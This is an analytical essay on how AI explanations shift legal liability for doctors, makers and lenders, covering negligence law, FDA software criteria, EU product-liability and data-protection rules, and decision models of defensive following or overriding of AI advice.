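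Human judgement sometimes improves results. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that when an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. A fall in acceptance of a model's recommendations is therefore not in itself a failure.

Overconfident people should also respond to evidence about their own record. After Zara gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had achieved, those who had overruled the system most often began to follow it more. In the bread-shop game, people who could compare their running profit with the AI's followed its advice 48.2% of the time, not clearly more than the 45.2% for people with only general information.

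The effect of accountability is harder to interpret. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that a reviewer will examine their decisions. If that half overrides the advice more often, they might be acting out of fear, or they might have thought harder and found more faults in the advice. The increase suggests defensive rejection only if participants' private beliefs about the best choice stay the same.

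It is also hard to tell from where overrides occur whether the prospect of review or honest doubt caused them. Reviewers concentrate on deaths and large losses, which often follow difficult decisions, where honest doubt is common too. A hospital could separate the two causes by announcing that it will review only the cases of patients with odd record numbers. These patients are no harder to treat than the others, so extra overrides among them would have to come from the prospect of review.

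Researchers would need to vary both the explanation and the liability risk to measure how much liability adds to the explanation's effect. Suppose doctors accept 60% of an AI's advice, but only 45% when they can see how it works. If acceptance falls only to 50% among doctors guaranteed protection from claims, liability accounts for five of the 15 points. The forecasting experiment suggests that the part unrelated to liability could be large. Its participants were anonymous and had no reviewer to fear, but revealing a simple method cut the weight they gave to good advice by 13 points.

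## How an explanation changes legal exposure

How much liability should add to a doctor's reluctance depends on how a court or regulator would treat the explanation after something went wrong. Decided cases offer little guidance. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare Delivery* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) analysed 31 American reports of AI interfering with patient care. Only 12 were legal cases, and the main problem highlighted was insurers using AI to deny claims, not doctors following or overriding advice. The search was not exhaustive, but most of what lawyers say about explanations and medical negligence is still prediction, whereas credit, product and data-protection law already contain written rules.

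### Negligence

In a negligence case, an AI's explanation is part of what the professional could have known when making the decision. Suppose an AI recommends a high dose of noradrenaline, mainly because of very low blood pressure, but a nurse has already noted that the pressure sensor has slipped. A doctor who follows the advice will struggle to argue that nobody could have spotted the mistake. If instead the reading is real, the advice is right and the doctor overrides it, the patient's lawyer can show that the reason for the advice was on the doctor's screen.

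Compared with advice that comes without reasons, an explanation should affect the doctor's position roughly like this:

| Decision that led to harm | Reasons looked sound | Reasons had a visible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
| Overrode right advice | Harder to defend | Easier to defend |

Blackman and Veerapen quote a legal argument that someone who follows a wrong prediction breaches the standard of care only if the reasons for departing from it were "sufficiently obvious to a professional". On this view, a subtle flaw in an explanation adds little legal exposure. Courts also generally compare specialists with other specialists, so a misleading heatmap of a mole could count against a dermatologist, who would be expected to notice the flaw, but not against a family doctor.

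The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, analyses AI oversight with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is negligent for skipping a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that checking a recommendation from scratch takes $300 of a specialist's time, and that one unchecked recommendation in 1,000 causes $200,000 of harm. P × L is $200, so skipping the check is not negligent. If an explanation points to the one test result that matters, the check might cost $10, and skipping it becomes negligent.

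This resembles the cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues gave of why people check AI advice, except that courts weigh the patient's loss instead of the user's reward. A user who did not check the advice therefore has the weakest excuse when the explanation made checking easy.

The formula is only a guide, however. In malpractice cases, courts usually rely heavily on what competent professionals normally do, so a doctor may avoid liability for ignoring explanations as long as most of her colleagues ignore them too. Htin also points out that some AI systems find patterns in scans that people cannot see. The burden of checking is then effectively infinite, and a heatmap would not reduce it much, because heatmaps show only where the pattern is.

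Some scholars think doctors who follow a black-box AI's recommendation are almost defenceless if the patient is injured. According to one argument in Blackman and Veerapen's review, the doctor can say that the recommendation seemed reasonable, but when the patient replies that the injury proves it was not, the doctor has no reasons to offer in return. Other scholars answer that courts ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, not whether she understood the machine, and that doctors already rely on MRI scanners without being able to explain how they work.

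Blackman and Veerapen reject the MRI comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in those guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors use them without having to follow them blindly.

The patient's reply is legally weak because a bad outcome does not prove carelessness, and the doctor could cite the system's results in trials. But good results are mainly evidence that consulting the AI was reasonable. They are weaker evidence that following its advice was reasonable for this patient, and an explanation can help establish whether it was.

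Htin also worries about hindsight bias. Judges and jurors who know that a patient died may assume that somebody failed to take a precaution, and this assumption is harder to rebut when no expert can reconstruct what the AI did. A faithful explanation would make it easier to rebut, but could also worsen the bias, because a line that a doctor skimmed among dozens may look like an obvious warning to people who know the outcome.

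### Maker or user

After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin uses the case to illustrate the "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a system they could not realistically supervise. Explanations could make liability sponges more common in medicine by making supervision look realistic even when it is not.

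An explanation is most likely to change legal exposure through the learned-intermediary doctrine. In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor, as the learned intermediary, weighs the warning against the patient's needs. A company that sells an AI with explanations can argue that it gave the doctor everything she needed to judge the AI's advice. This argument is weaker for a black box, because a doctor who cannot evaluate a recommendation cannot properly fill that role.

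If courts apply the learned intermediary doctrine to AI explanations, a good explanation would move liability exposure from the maker to the doctor. This is a prediction by analogy, because courts developed the doctrine for drugs and implants, and American judges have disagreed about whether software is a product. The doctrine is a defense against claims that the maker failed to warn, not claims that the design was faulty. It applies only if the warning was adequate, so a fluent explanation that concealed the system's known weaknesses would not protect the maker.

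### The American test for medical software

A US statute on medical devices contains a similar idea. Since 2016, software that advises health professionals has not counted as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate software that meets all four conditions, or review it before sale. An explanation can therefore greatly reduce the maker's regulatory exposure.

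*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation. The agency issued this nonbinding final guidance on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes criticism of the previous interpretation, from 2022.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers tell users:

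- who the software is for and which patients it covers
- what information goes in, and how good that information has to be
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, in plain language
- what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including missing or unexpected data

Much of this information describes the system rather than the individual recommendation. A black-box model is not automatically excluded, since a maker can describe the model's method, data and test results without revealing the calculation. But the FDA says doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to their patient.

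No explanation would be enough for many of the systems in the experiments described earlier. An AI that reads X-rays or photographs of moles fails the first condition. The FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. That would probably rule out software for hourly sepsis dosing. The test matters more for slower decisions. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include a program that follows practice guidelines to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, for a doctor with the time and training to understand them.

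The weak point is the assumption that doctors will rely less on a recommendation if they can review the reasons for it. The FDA attributes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, mainly to time pressure and heavy automation. But in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, medical students moved further towards wrong advice when it came with reasons. The legal test concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and the FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". Software could therefore pass the legal test while making over-reliance worse.

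Even if the software falls outside device law, a patient can still sue the doctor for negligence. The explanatory material that kept it outside that law could help the patient show that the doctor had the means to catch the mistake.

The maker gives up a possible defence by staying outside device law, but that defence is usually of little use. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims. Most devices, including most AI devices, go through a less demanding review, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court allowed claims over such a device to proceed.

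### When opacity raises exposure

European law is about to make it a poor strategy to sell a system nobody can explain in the hope that nobody can prove it defective. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. After a correction in May 2026, the new rules cover products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law.

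If an AI sold in 2027 recommends a dose that kills a patient, the family must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which might include stored explanations, logs and test results. It can also require the maker to present this evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The court must weigh the maker's interest in protecting trade secrets and can keep them confidential. The maker can ask for relevant evidence from the family in the same way.

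The family still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will presume a defect if any of these is true:

- the maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use

The court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the family shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for technical or scientific reasons. The family might show likelihood with evidence that the AI gave similar patients doses far outside the guidelines. Htin's description of this rule omits the likelihood requirement. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

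Under the Directive, opacity can shift the burden of proof to the maker, though it doesn't create liability by itself. The maker then needs to show what the system did, and is better placed to do so with faithful explanations on file, unless those explanations reveal the defect.

The outcome is less clear if the system never stored an explanation. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a maker may be able to avoid the first presumption by saying it has nothing to hand over. The family would then have to rely on the complexity rule. No court has yet had the chance to settle this.

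Makers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The test is objective, so a maker who chose not to use an established explanation method that would have revealed the defect presumably cannot plead ignorance. Better explanation methods should therefore weaken the defence even for makers that ignore them.

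European law also differs from the learned-intermediary doctrine in that a maker owes the patient the same amount even if a third party, such as a careless doctor, contributed to the harm. An explanation that should have alerted the doctor may help the patient sue her under national negligence law without releasing the maker from liability. The European Commission had proposed rules on disclosure and presumptions for fault-based claims as well, which could have applied to professional users, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

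The Directive covers death, injury, psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a rejected borrower or a company with a bad audit cannot claim under it. A hospital that builds an AI for its own use can count as the manufacturer, and would then face a manufacturer's legal exposure as well as its own.

Htin goes further and proposes that courts treat the use of a black box in a high-stakes setting without aids such as heatmaps and uncertainty estimates as a breach of duty in itself. This is not existing law. The proposal has some appeal because hospitals and lenders choose the systems that their staff have to supervise. But heatmaps are a doubtful requirement, since they did not protect lay people from wrong predictions in the skin study by Xu and colleagues. Requiring evidence that users can catch the system's errors would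 fit the research better than requiring a particular display.

### Explanations as evidence

A stored explanation can become evidence even if nobody wrote it for use in court. Mansi and colleagues call such material "legally actionable." For example, a doctor's notes contain no legal information, but either side can use them in a malpractice suit.

American courts have begun to decide whether material that people produce with AI is protected in litigation. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026) describes two cases. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant acting without a lawyer's direction used Claude to analyse possible charges and defences, then gave the results to his lawyer. The court refused to treat them as confidential. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the court protected the material because it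 reflected her own legal strategy. The firm concludes that courts are applying ordinary rules of evidence to AI material.

Both disputes concerned people using chatbots to prepare for litigation, so neither settles whether a hospital or bank must hand over an explanation it stored during normal work. If anything, such an explanation should be easier to obtain, because nobody prepared it for a lawsuit or to get legal advice. The other side would still have to show that the explanation was relevant and the request proportionate to the case.

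Whether an explanation helps a defendant depends on who is being sued. When a patient sues a doctor, what the doctor saw matters most. An explanation that misreported the model but looked convincing may help the doctor, because it makes her trust in the advice more reasonable. When the patient sues the model's maker, what the model did matters most, and the same explanation may count heavily against the company because it misled the user. A record of what appeared on the screen is therefore useful even when the explanation is unfaithful, as long as nobody treats it as a record of how the model worked.

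That mistake is easy to make and could lead a court to miss the kind of discrimination that GPT-3.5's reasons left out in the nursing example. One of the scholars in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues that expert witnesses will want the model's parameters, training data and test results instead of its generated explanations, and may need to test the system themselves. Even that evidence may not resolve the question for a jury. Mansi and colleagues cite research in which public defenders had performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case against it.

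A hospital could respond by not storing explanations. This would remove evidence of warnings that doctors ignored, but also evidence that doctors had good reasons for their decisions. An American court could penalize a hospital that deleted existing records once it expected a lawsuit.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the act, rules out answers such as "you did not reach the required score" and makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender whose system cannot produce the reasons therefore risks liability for every refusal, even if the refusal was fair. This is the clearest case in which opacity creates liability without any injury or accident.

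Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because of frequent changes of address, but the notice, generated from an approximation of the model, gives a short credit history as the reason. The lender has broken the rule, even though the unfaithful reason is plausible and the applicant may well believe it. If a loan officer refuses an application that the model approved, the notice must give the officer's reasons.

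An applicant can recover actual losses plus punitive damages of up to $10,000. In a class action, punitive damages can reach $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. The lender normally pays these damages, and the individual officer is more likely to worry about the employer's reaction.

Explanations raise a different problem when they reveal that a lender's model may discriminate. If the model uses race or sex directly, the explanation is evidence of unlawful discrimination. More often, the explanation will show that the model relies on something correlated with race, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Whether this is unlawful can depend on intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the US Supreme Court held that a state does not intend to discriminate against women merely because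 it knows that a rule will disadvantage them. It must have chosen the rule at least partly because it would disadvantage them.

A lender that keeps the neighbourhood factor after seeing the explanation will have to say why. Keeping it is not automatically an admission of discrimination, but the lack of a good business reason could help persuade a court that the lender intended the discriminatory effect. A lender that investigates and removes the factor can use the same explanation to show that it acted responsibly.

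Another theory, disparate impact, requires no proof of intent. It applies when a neutral rule harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. The US government has been moving away from it. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the theory from Regulation B. State laws may still allow disparate impact claims.

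Refusing to look inside the model would not be a safe alternative, because the lender still has to give each rejected applicant accurate reasons.

### Rights to an explanation

Scholars long disagreed about whether Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Blackman and Veerapen report that sceptics argued the right appeared only in the regulation's non-binding introduction. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that the binding text contains the right.

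The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When she asked for the logic behind this, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of other scores to compare with hers.

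The judges held that the firm had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result, might suffice. The system's complexity did not excuse the firm from explaining the decision. The firm also had to explain how the favourable result it had sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

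The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal duty, at least for these decisions. Counterfactual explanations suit customers because they are short, but they may be less useful in a later lawsuit. Mansi and colleagues cite research in which judges did not find them intuitive.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that wants to protect its formula must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A scoring firm that wrongly withholds information therefore risks compensation claims and GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

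The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender may not be able to avoid it by having an employee sign off each one. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), in which the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer over-relies on the scores and accepts nearly all of them, the decision may therefore still be legally automated, and the applicant may have a right to an explanation. That right may not apply if the officer really weighs each application.

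Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company or public body makes a decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right applies even if a person makes the final decision. The explanation has to cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, so a lender may need a record of whether its officer followed the AI's recommendation and why.

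It is doubtful that anyone can use this right in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed much of the AI Act. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 therefore seems to be formally in force but to apply to little or nothing.

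From 2 August 2028, makers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices must design it so that users can interpret the output. A system that does not meet this requirement might also be presumed defective under the Product Liability Directive. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act will help patients less, because it applies to the Act's stand-alone list of high-risk systems and most medical AI is on the product list.

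## When following or overriding the AI is the legally safer choice

Suppose a doctor cares only about her own liability and must either follow an AI's recommendation or override it. Which choice is safer depends on three quantities:

- p, the chance that the advice is right for this patient
- a, the chance that she will be liable if she follows wrong advice
- b, the chance that she will be liable if she overrides right advice

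If she follows the advice, she is exposed only when it is wrong, so her risk is (1 − p) × a. If she overrides it, her risk is p × b. Overriding is therefore safer when p × b < (1 − p) × a, which is the same as

b/a < (1 − p)/p

When p is 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.43. If a is 10% and b is 3%, the ratio b/a is 0.3 and overriding is safer, with a risk of 2.1% against 3% for following. If b is 6% instead, overriding carries a risk of 4.2%, so following is safer.

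The condition treats both kinds of liability as equally costly, but a and b can instead stand for expected costs. It also assumes that a doctor who overrides wrong advice then makes the right decision. When several doses are possible, she may replace one wrong dose with another, so overriding is somewhat riskier than the formula implies.

### When self-protection conflicts with honest judgement

The condition is equivalent to p < a/(a + b). If a is 10% and b is 3%, overriding is legally safer whenever the advice is less than 77% likely to be right. But a doctor who cared only about the patient, and thought the two mistakes equally harmful, would override only below 50%. Between 50% and 77%, following the advice is better for the patient but overriding it is safer for the doctor, which is the condition for defensive rejection. If a is 3% and b is 10%, the legal threshold falls to 23%, and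 a doctor who thinks the advice is 23% to 50% likely to be right has a motive for defensive acceptance.

The patient's interest and the doctor's legal interest don't conflict if liability is proportional to harm. Suppose following a wrong dose from the AI does twice as much harm as overriding a right one. For the patient's sake, the doctor should then follow the AI only if she is at least 67% confident that its dose is right. Her threshold for minimizing liability would be the same if a court were twice as likely to hold her liable for following a wrong dose as for overriding a right one.

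Liability is often out of proportion to harm because it depends on which way the person departs from the advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who faces an extra penalty for mistakes made against a recommendation. For example, a judge who considers wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing a defendant equally bad would release anyone with a less than 50% chance of absconding or reoffending. If a wrong release is three times as bad for the judge when the algorithm has recommended jail, the threshold drops to 25%. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that such penalties make people follow recommendations too often, sometimes so often that decisions would be better without recommendations. They suggest that the algorithm should make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

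They also note that cautious departures from the AI's advice usually attract less blame. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may irritate an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. In the condition, b is large if she skips a scan that the AI recommended and small if she orders one that it considered unnecessary. Liability should therefore encourage her to accept advice to scan and reject advice not to scan.

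### How an explanation changes the safer choice

An explanation can change p, a and b at once. The invented figures below start from a case in which following is slightly safer.

| What the doctor sees | p | a | b | Risk if she follows | Risk if she overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 70% | 8% | 4% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Convincing reasons | 80% | 6% | 6% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Reasons with a visible flaw | 40% | 12% | 2% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
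| Reasons she had no time to check | 70% | 12% | 4% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

An explanation that gives convincing reasons makes following the AI safer, and one with a visible flaw makes overriding it safer. In both cases, the doctor's legal position shifts in the same direction as her belief in the advice. In the last row, the explanation gives her no useful information, but a court might think she should have checked it. This increases her liability risk if she follows wrong advice, so overriding becomes safer even though she is no more doubtful than before. An explanation can therefore shift the legally safer choice toward either following or overriding.

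An explanation that helps a doctor tell right advice from wrong moves p, her confidence in the advice, towards 100% when the advice is right and towards zero when it is wrong. At those extremes, the legally safer choice is usually also the better one for the patient. If following the advice is legally safer only when p is above 77%, a doctor who is 60% sure of good advice has a defensive reason to reject it, but one who is 90% sure does not. An explanation that is merely persuasive would also raise her confidence above the threshold when the advice is wrong.

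### An oracle and a colleague

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) compares two extreme kinds of medical AI. The "Oracle" gives no reasons, while the "AI Colleague" explains its conclusions as fully as another doctor would.

With the Oracle, a doctor who rejects correct advice bears the whole liability, L, while one who follows wrong advice bears only part of it or none. She can argue that the machine's agreement is evidence that she was not careless, and that a defective product misled her. Suppose L is 100 and her share after following wrong advice is 40. Agreeing is safer whenever the AI is right more than 40/140, or 29%, of the time. At 70% accuracy, her expected liability is 12 if she agrees and 70 if she disagrees. Wei and colleagues conclude that doctors would agree strategically, and regard this as a new form of defensive medicine.

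The doctor's share of the liability may be larger than they suppose. As they point out, patients who find it too hard to prove a defect in a complex system may sue the doctor instead. If she bore all the liability, the threshold would be 50%.

With the AI Colleague, the doctor bears the full liability for either mistake, because the explanation should have shown her whether to agree. She can agree every time or assess each recommendation independently. Wei and colleagues describe her by her diligence, k, and the system by its accuracy, p, and explainability, E, all on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that

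chance of catching wrong advice = k × p × E

chance of rejecting right advice = (1 − k) × (1 − p × E)

For p = 0.7, E = 0.9 and L = 100, the expected costs are:

| Strategy | From accepting wrong advice | From rejecting right advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Check, diligence 0.8 | 14.9 | 5.2 | 20.1 |
| Check, diligence 0.4 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 38.0 |

The careful doctor gains by checking. The careless one rejects so much good advice that she would do better to agree every time. Checking pays if diligence is above

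(1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE]

which is about 0.58 here. If explainability falls to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.81, so poor explanations make checking worthwhile only for very diligent doctors. A more accurate AI has a similar effect. At 90% accuracy and the original explainability, the threshold is 0.68, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more good advice to reject by accident.

A doctor below the threshold who always agrees with the AI is not behaving defensively. With the AI Colleague, she is equally liable for following wrong advice and for overriding correct advice, so minimising her liability also minimises her errors. The explanation removes her incentive to accept advice defensively because it ends the reduced liability for following wrong advice.

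The contrast between the two systems comes partly from how Wei and colleagues set up the comparison. They let the doctor assess the AI Colleague's advice case by case, but with the Oracle they compare only agreeing and disagreeing. Their formula also implies that as explainability approaches zero, so does the chance of catching an error, however expert the doctor is. In practice, though, a doctor can examine the patient and conclude that an unexplained dose is absurd.

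Measured rates are a better guide than an assumed formula. If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice carry equal liability, checking the AI's advice lowers the risk when the user rejects more wrong advice than right advice. In the earlier example of an AI that was right 80 times in 100, a user who always agreed would have made 20 mistakes. The baseline user made 32 and the helped user made 18, so only the helped user did better by checking. Explanations may not turn a baseline user into a helped one if they raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike, as they often did in the experiments.

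Full liability also depends on the explanation being faithful. If the explanation hides an error that a diligent doctor could not have found, or makes correct advice look wrong, Wei and colleagues would hold the maker responsible. A system with unreliable explanations therefore falls between their two extremes.

They argue that once a system is accurate enough to be certified, explainability matters more to its maker than accuracy, because explainability shifts responsibility to the doctor. They also want certification to consider explainability. But this gives makers a reason to add explanations whether or not those explanations help anyone catch mistakes.

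### Accuracy, lawsuits and patients

The model assumes that the doctor knows how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right 70% of the time but she thinks it is right 90% of the time, she will use a diligence threshold of 0.68 instead of 0.58. A doctor with diligence of 0.65 would then stop checking, even though checking would cut her expected cost from 30 to about 27.

This kind of mistake also weakens the case for putting all liability on the user. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) models a maker who chooses how accurate its AI will be and a user who decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own judgement. If she knows the AI's true accuracy, full user liability works best. The maker still has a reason to invest in accuracy because users pay less for a system that exposes them to more liability. If she overestimates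 the accuracy, the maker can exploit her error and she may put in too little effort, so it can be better to make the maker share the liability. The medical students described earlier behaved as if the AI was more accurate than it was, and even more so when they saw explanations.

Wei and colleagues also assume that every mistake leads to liability, but many injured patients never sue, and many who do cannot prove negligence. If this reduces a and b in the same proportion, the safer choice stays the same but matters less. In their example, checking saves the careful doctor about 10 units. If only one mistake in 20 led to liability, checking would save her about 0.5, which might not justify the time it took.

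Doctors act on the legal risk they perceive, which may be quite different from their actual risk. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, cite research showing that doctors misjudge their legal risk and that policy changes barely alter their perception of it. They suggest that doctors who expect to be liable for disregarding an AI may hesitate to use their own judgement, while those who expect to be responsible whatever they do may ignore the AI. The ten doctors they interviewed considered clinical judgement the best protection for patients and themselves, but worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI in a busy hospital.

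Concern for patients narrows the range in which defensive behaviour pays. Suppose either mistake does 100 units of harm to the patient, and the doctor's expected liability is 30 for following wrong advice and 10 for overriding right advice. If she cared only about liability, she would override below 75% confidence. If she gives the patient's harm the same weight as her own losses, she overrides when

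p × (100 + 10) < (1 − p) × (100 + 30)

or below 54%. The range for defensive rejection shrinks from 25 percentage points to four.

### Advice that departs from normal practice

The most important omission is the protection that standard care gives. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, went through eight scenarios, depending on whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right and whether the doctor follows it. They are the legal scholars quoted earlier from AuntMinnie, who concluded that the law shields doctors as long as they follow the standard of care. If that is right, the condition gives very simple answers:

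| Situation | Following wrong advice | Overriding right advice | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends standard care | Protected | Exposed | Follow |
| AI recommends nonstandard care | Exposed | Protected | Override |
| Court treats the AI's advice as the standard | Protected | Exposed | Follow |

A patient with ovarian cancer would normally receive 15 mg per kilogram of bevacizumab, a cancer drug, every three weeks. If the AI recommends 75 mg per kilogram and the doctor thinks it is 90% likely to be right, giving that dose exposes the doctor to liability in the other 10% of cases. Giving the standard dose never does, so b is zero and overriding the AI is legally safer unless its advice is certain to be right. Defensive rejection is therefore most plausible when the AI recommends nonstandard care.

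An explanation might weaken this protection, since an override is harder to defend when the screen shows good reasons for the advice. Suppose b rises from zero to 1% while a is 10%. Following the advice is then safer only if it is more than 91% likely to be right. To change the safer choice, the explanation would have to be very convincing or also reduce a.

The last row of the table describes a future in which AI is part of the standard of care, which may eventually happen according to the same analysis, as reported by MedTech Dive. The main danger would then be defensive acceptance, in which clinicians follow the AI to protect themselves from liability.

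### Avoiding the AI altogether

A doctor who worries about what the AI might recommend can also decide not to ask. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model this choice for a doctor who cares about the patient, her income and her liability. Standard treatment protects her from liability, but nonstandard treatment exposes her to it if the patient is harmed. The AI's advice serves as evidence and does not replace the standard of care. Her liability risk falls if the AI supported the nonstandard treatment and rises if she went against its advice.

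Suppose a wrong treatment causes the patient a loss of 100 units, the AI is right 80% of the time, and using it causes the patient a loss of 2 units in money or worry. This example leaves out fees for now. The doctor thinks the standard treatment is 70% likely to be right. If she prescribes it without consulting the AI, the patient's expected loss is 30 units. If she consults the AI and follows it, the expected loss falls to 22 units, so the patient would want her to consult it.

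But there is a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that the AI will wrongly recommend the nonstandard treatment. If her liability would then be 100, consulting the AI adds 14 to her expected cost. The total is 36, so she prescribes the standard treatment without asking. If the hospital's software displayed the AI's advice automatically, she would still reject a nonstandard recommendation, even though she would think it 63% likely to be right.

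Dai and Singh find that doctors may avoid AI in uncertain cases where it would improve the decision. In this example, though, the doctor still consults the AI when the two treatments are equally likely to be right, which is when it helps most. Standard treatment would then cost 50, and consulting the AI would cost 32. She would avoid the AI here only if her liability exceeded 280, nearly three times the patient's loss.

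Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, find the same preference for avoiding advice over rejecting it. They study a 2024 US rule that bars federally funded health providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In their model, a doctor is liable if she follows wrong advice for a patient from a group on which the AI is less accurate. This liability makes her consult the AI less often, but she never ignores its advice once she has it, because consulting it has a cost. With an 80% accurate AI and the same costs as before, a doctor with no such liability would consult it whenever she thought one treatment was 22% to 78% likely to be right. A liability of 50 narrows the range to 32% to 68%, so the patients the rule is meant to protect get less help from the AI.

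Higher liability can eventually reverse doctors' avoidance of the AI, because the maker loses sales when they avoid it. In the model, the maker responds by improving accuracy for the disadvantaged group or making the AI equally accurate for everyone, and doctors use it more again. This recovery depends on the maker's costs and the size of the group. If serving the group is too expensive, the maker may abandon that group.

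In Dai and Singh's model, fees distort the use of AI in a different way. A doctor who has already made up her mind may consult the AI just to collect the fee. Johns Hopkins Medicine quotes Dai as saying that physicians would overuse AI "when they expect it to agree with their assessment", and attributes this largely to liability. In the model, however, the fee gives her a reason to consult an AI whose advice she will ignore, but because of liability she does so mainly when the AI is unlikely to disagree with her.

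A more accurate AI can even discourage the doctor from consulting it. Suppose she is 98% sure that the nonstandard treatment is right and will prescribe it whatever the AI says. If the patient is harmed, the AI's disagreement would add 100 units to her liability and its agreement would subtract 100. Consulting an AI that is 80% accurate adds 1.2 units to her expected liability, and consulting one that is 90% accurate adds 1.6. If the fee is worth 1.4 units to her after the patient's costs, she will consult the less accurate AI but not the more accurate one. The patient is no worse off, because she would have ignored either AI's advice.

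Neither the existing standard of care nor one based on the AI's advice is better for every patient. Dai and Singh find that making the AI's advice the standard would remove the doctor's reason to prescribe standard treatment without consulting the AI, but would also encourage some unnecessary use of the AI. If the penalty for departing from its advice were high enough, some doctors who wanted to prescribe a more lucrative nonstandard treatment would avoid consulting it.

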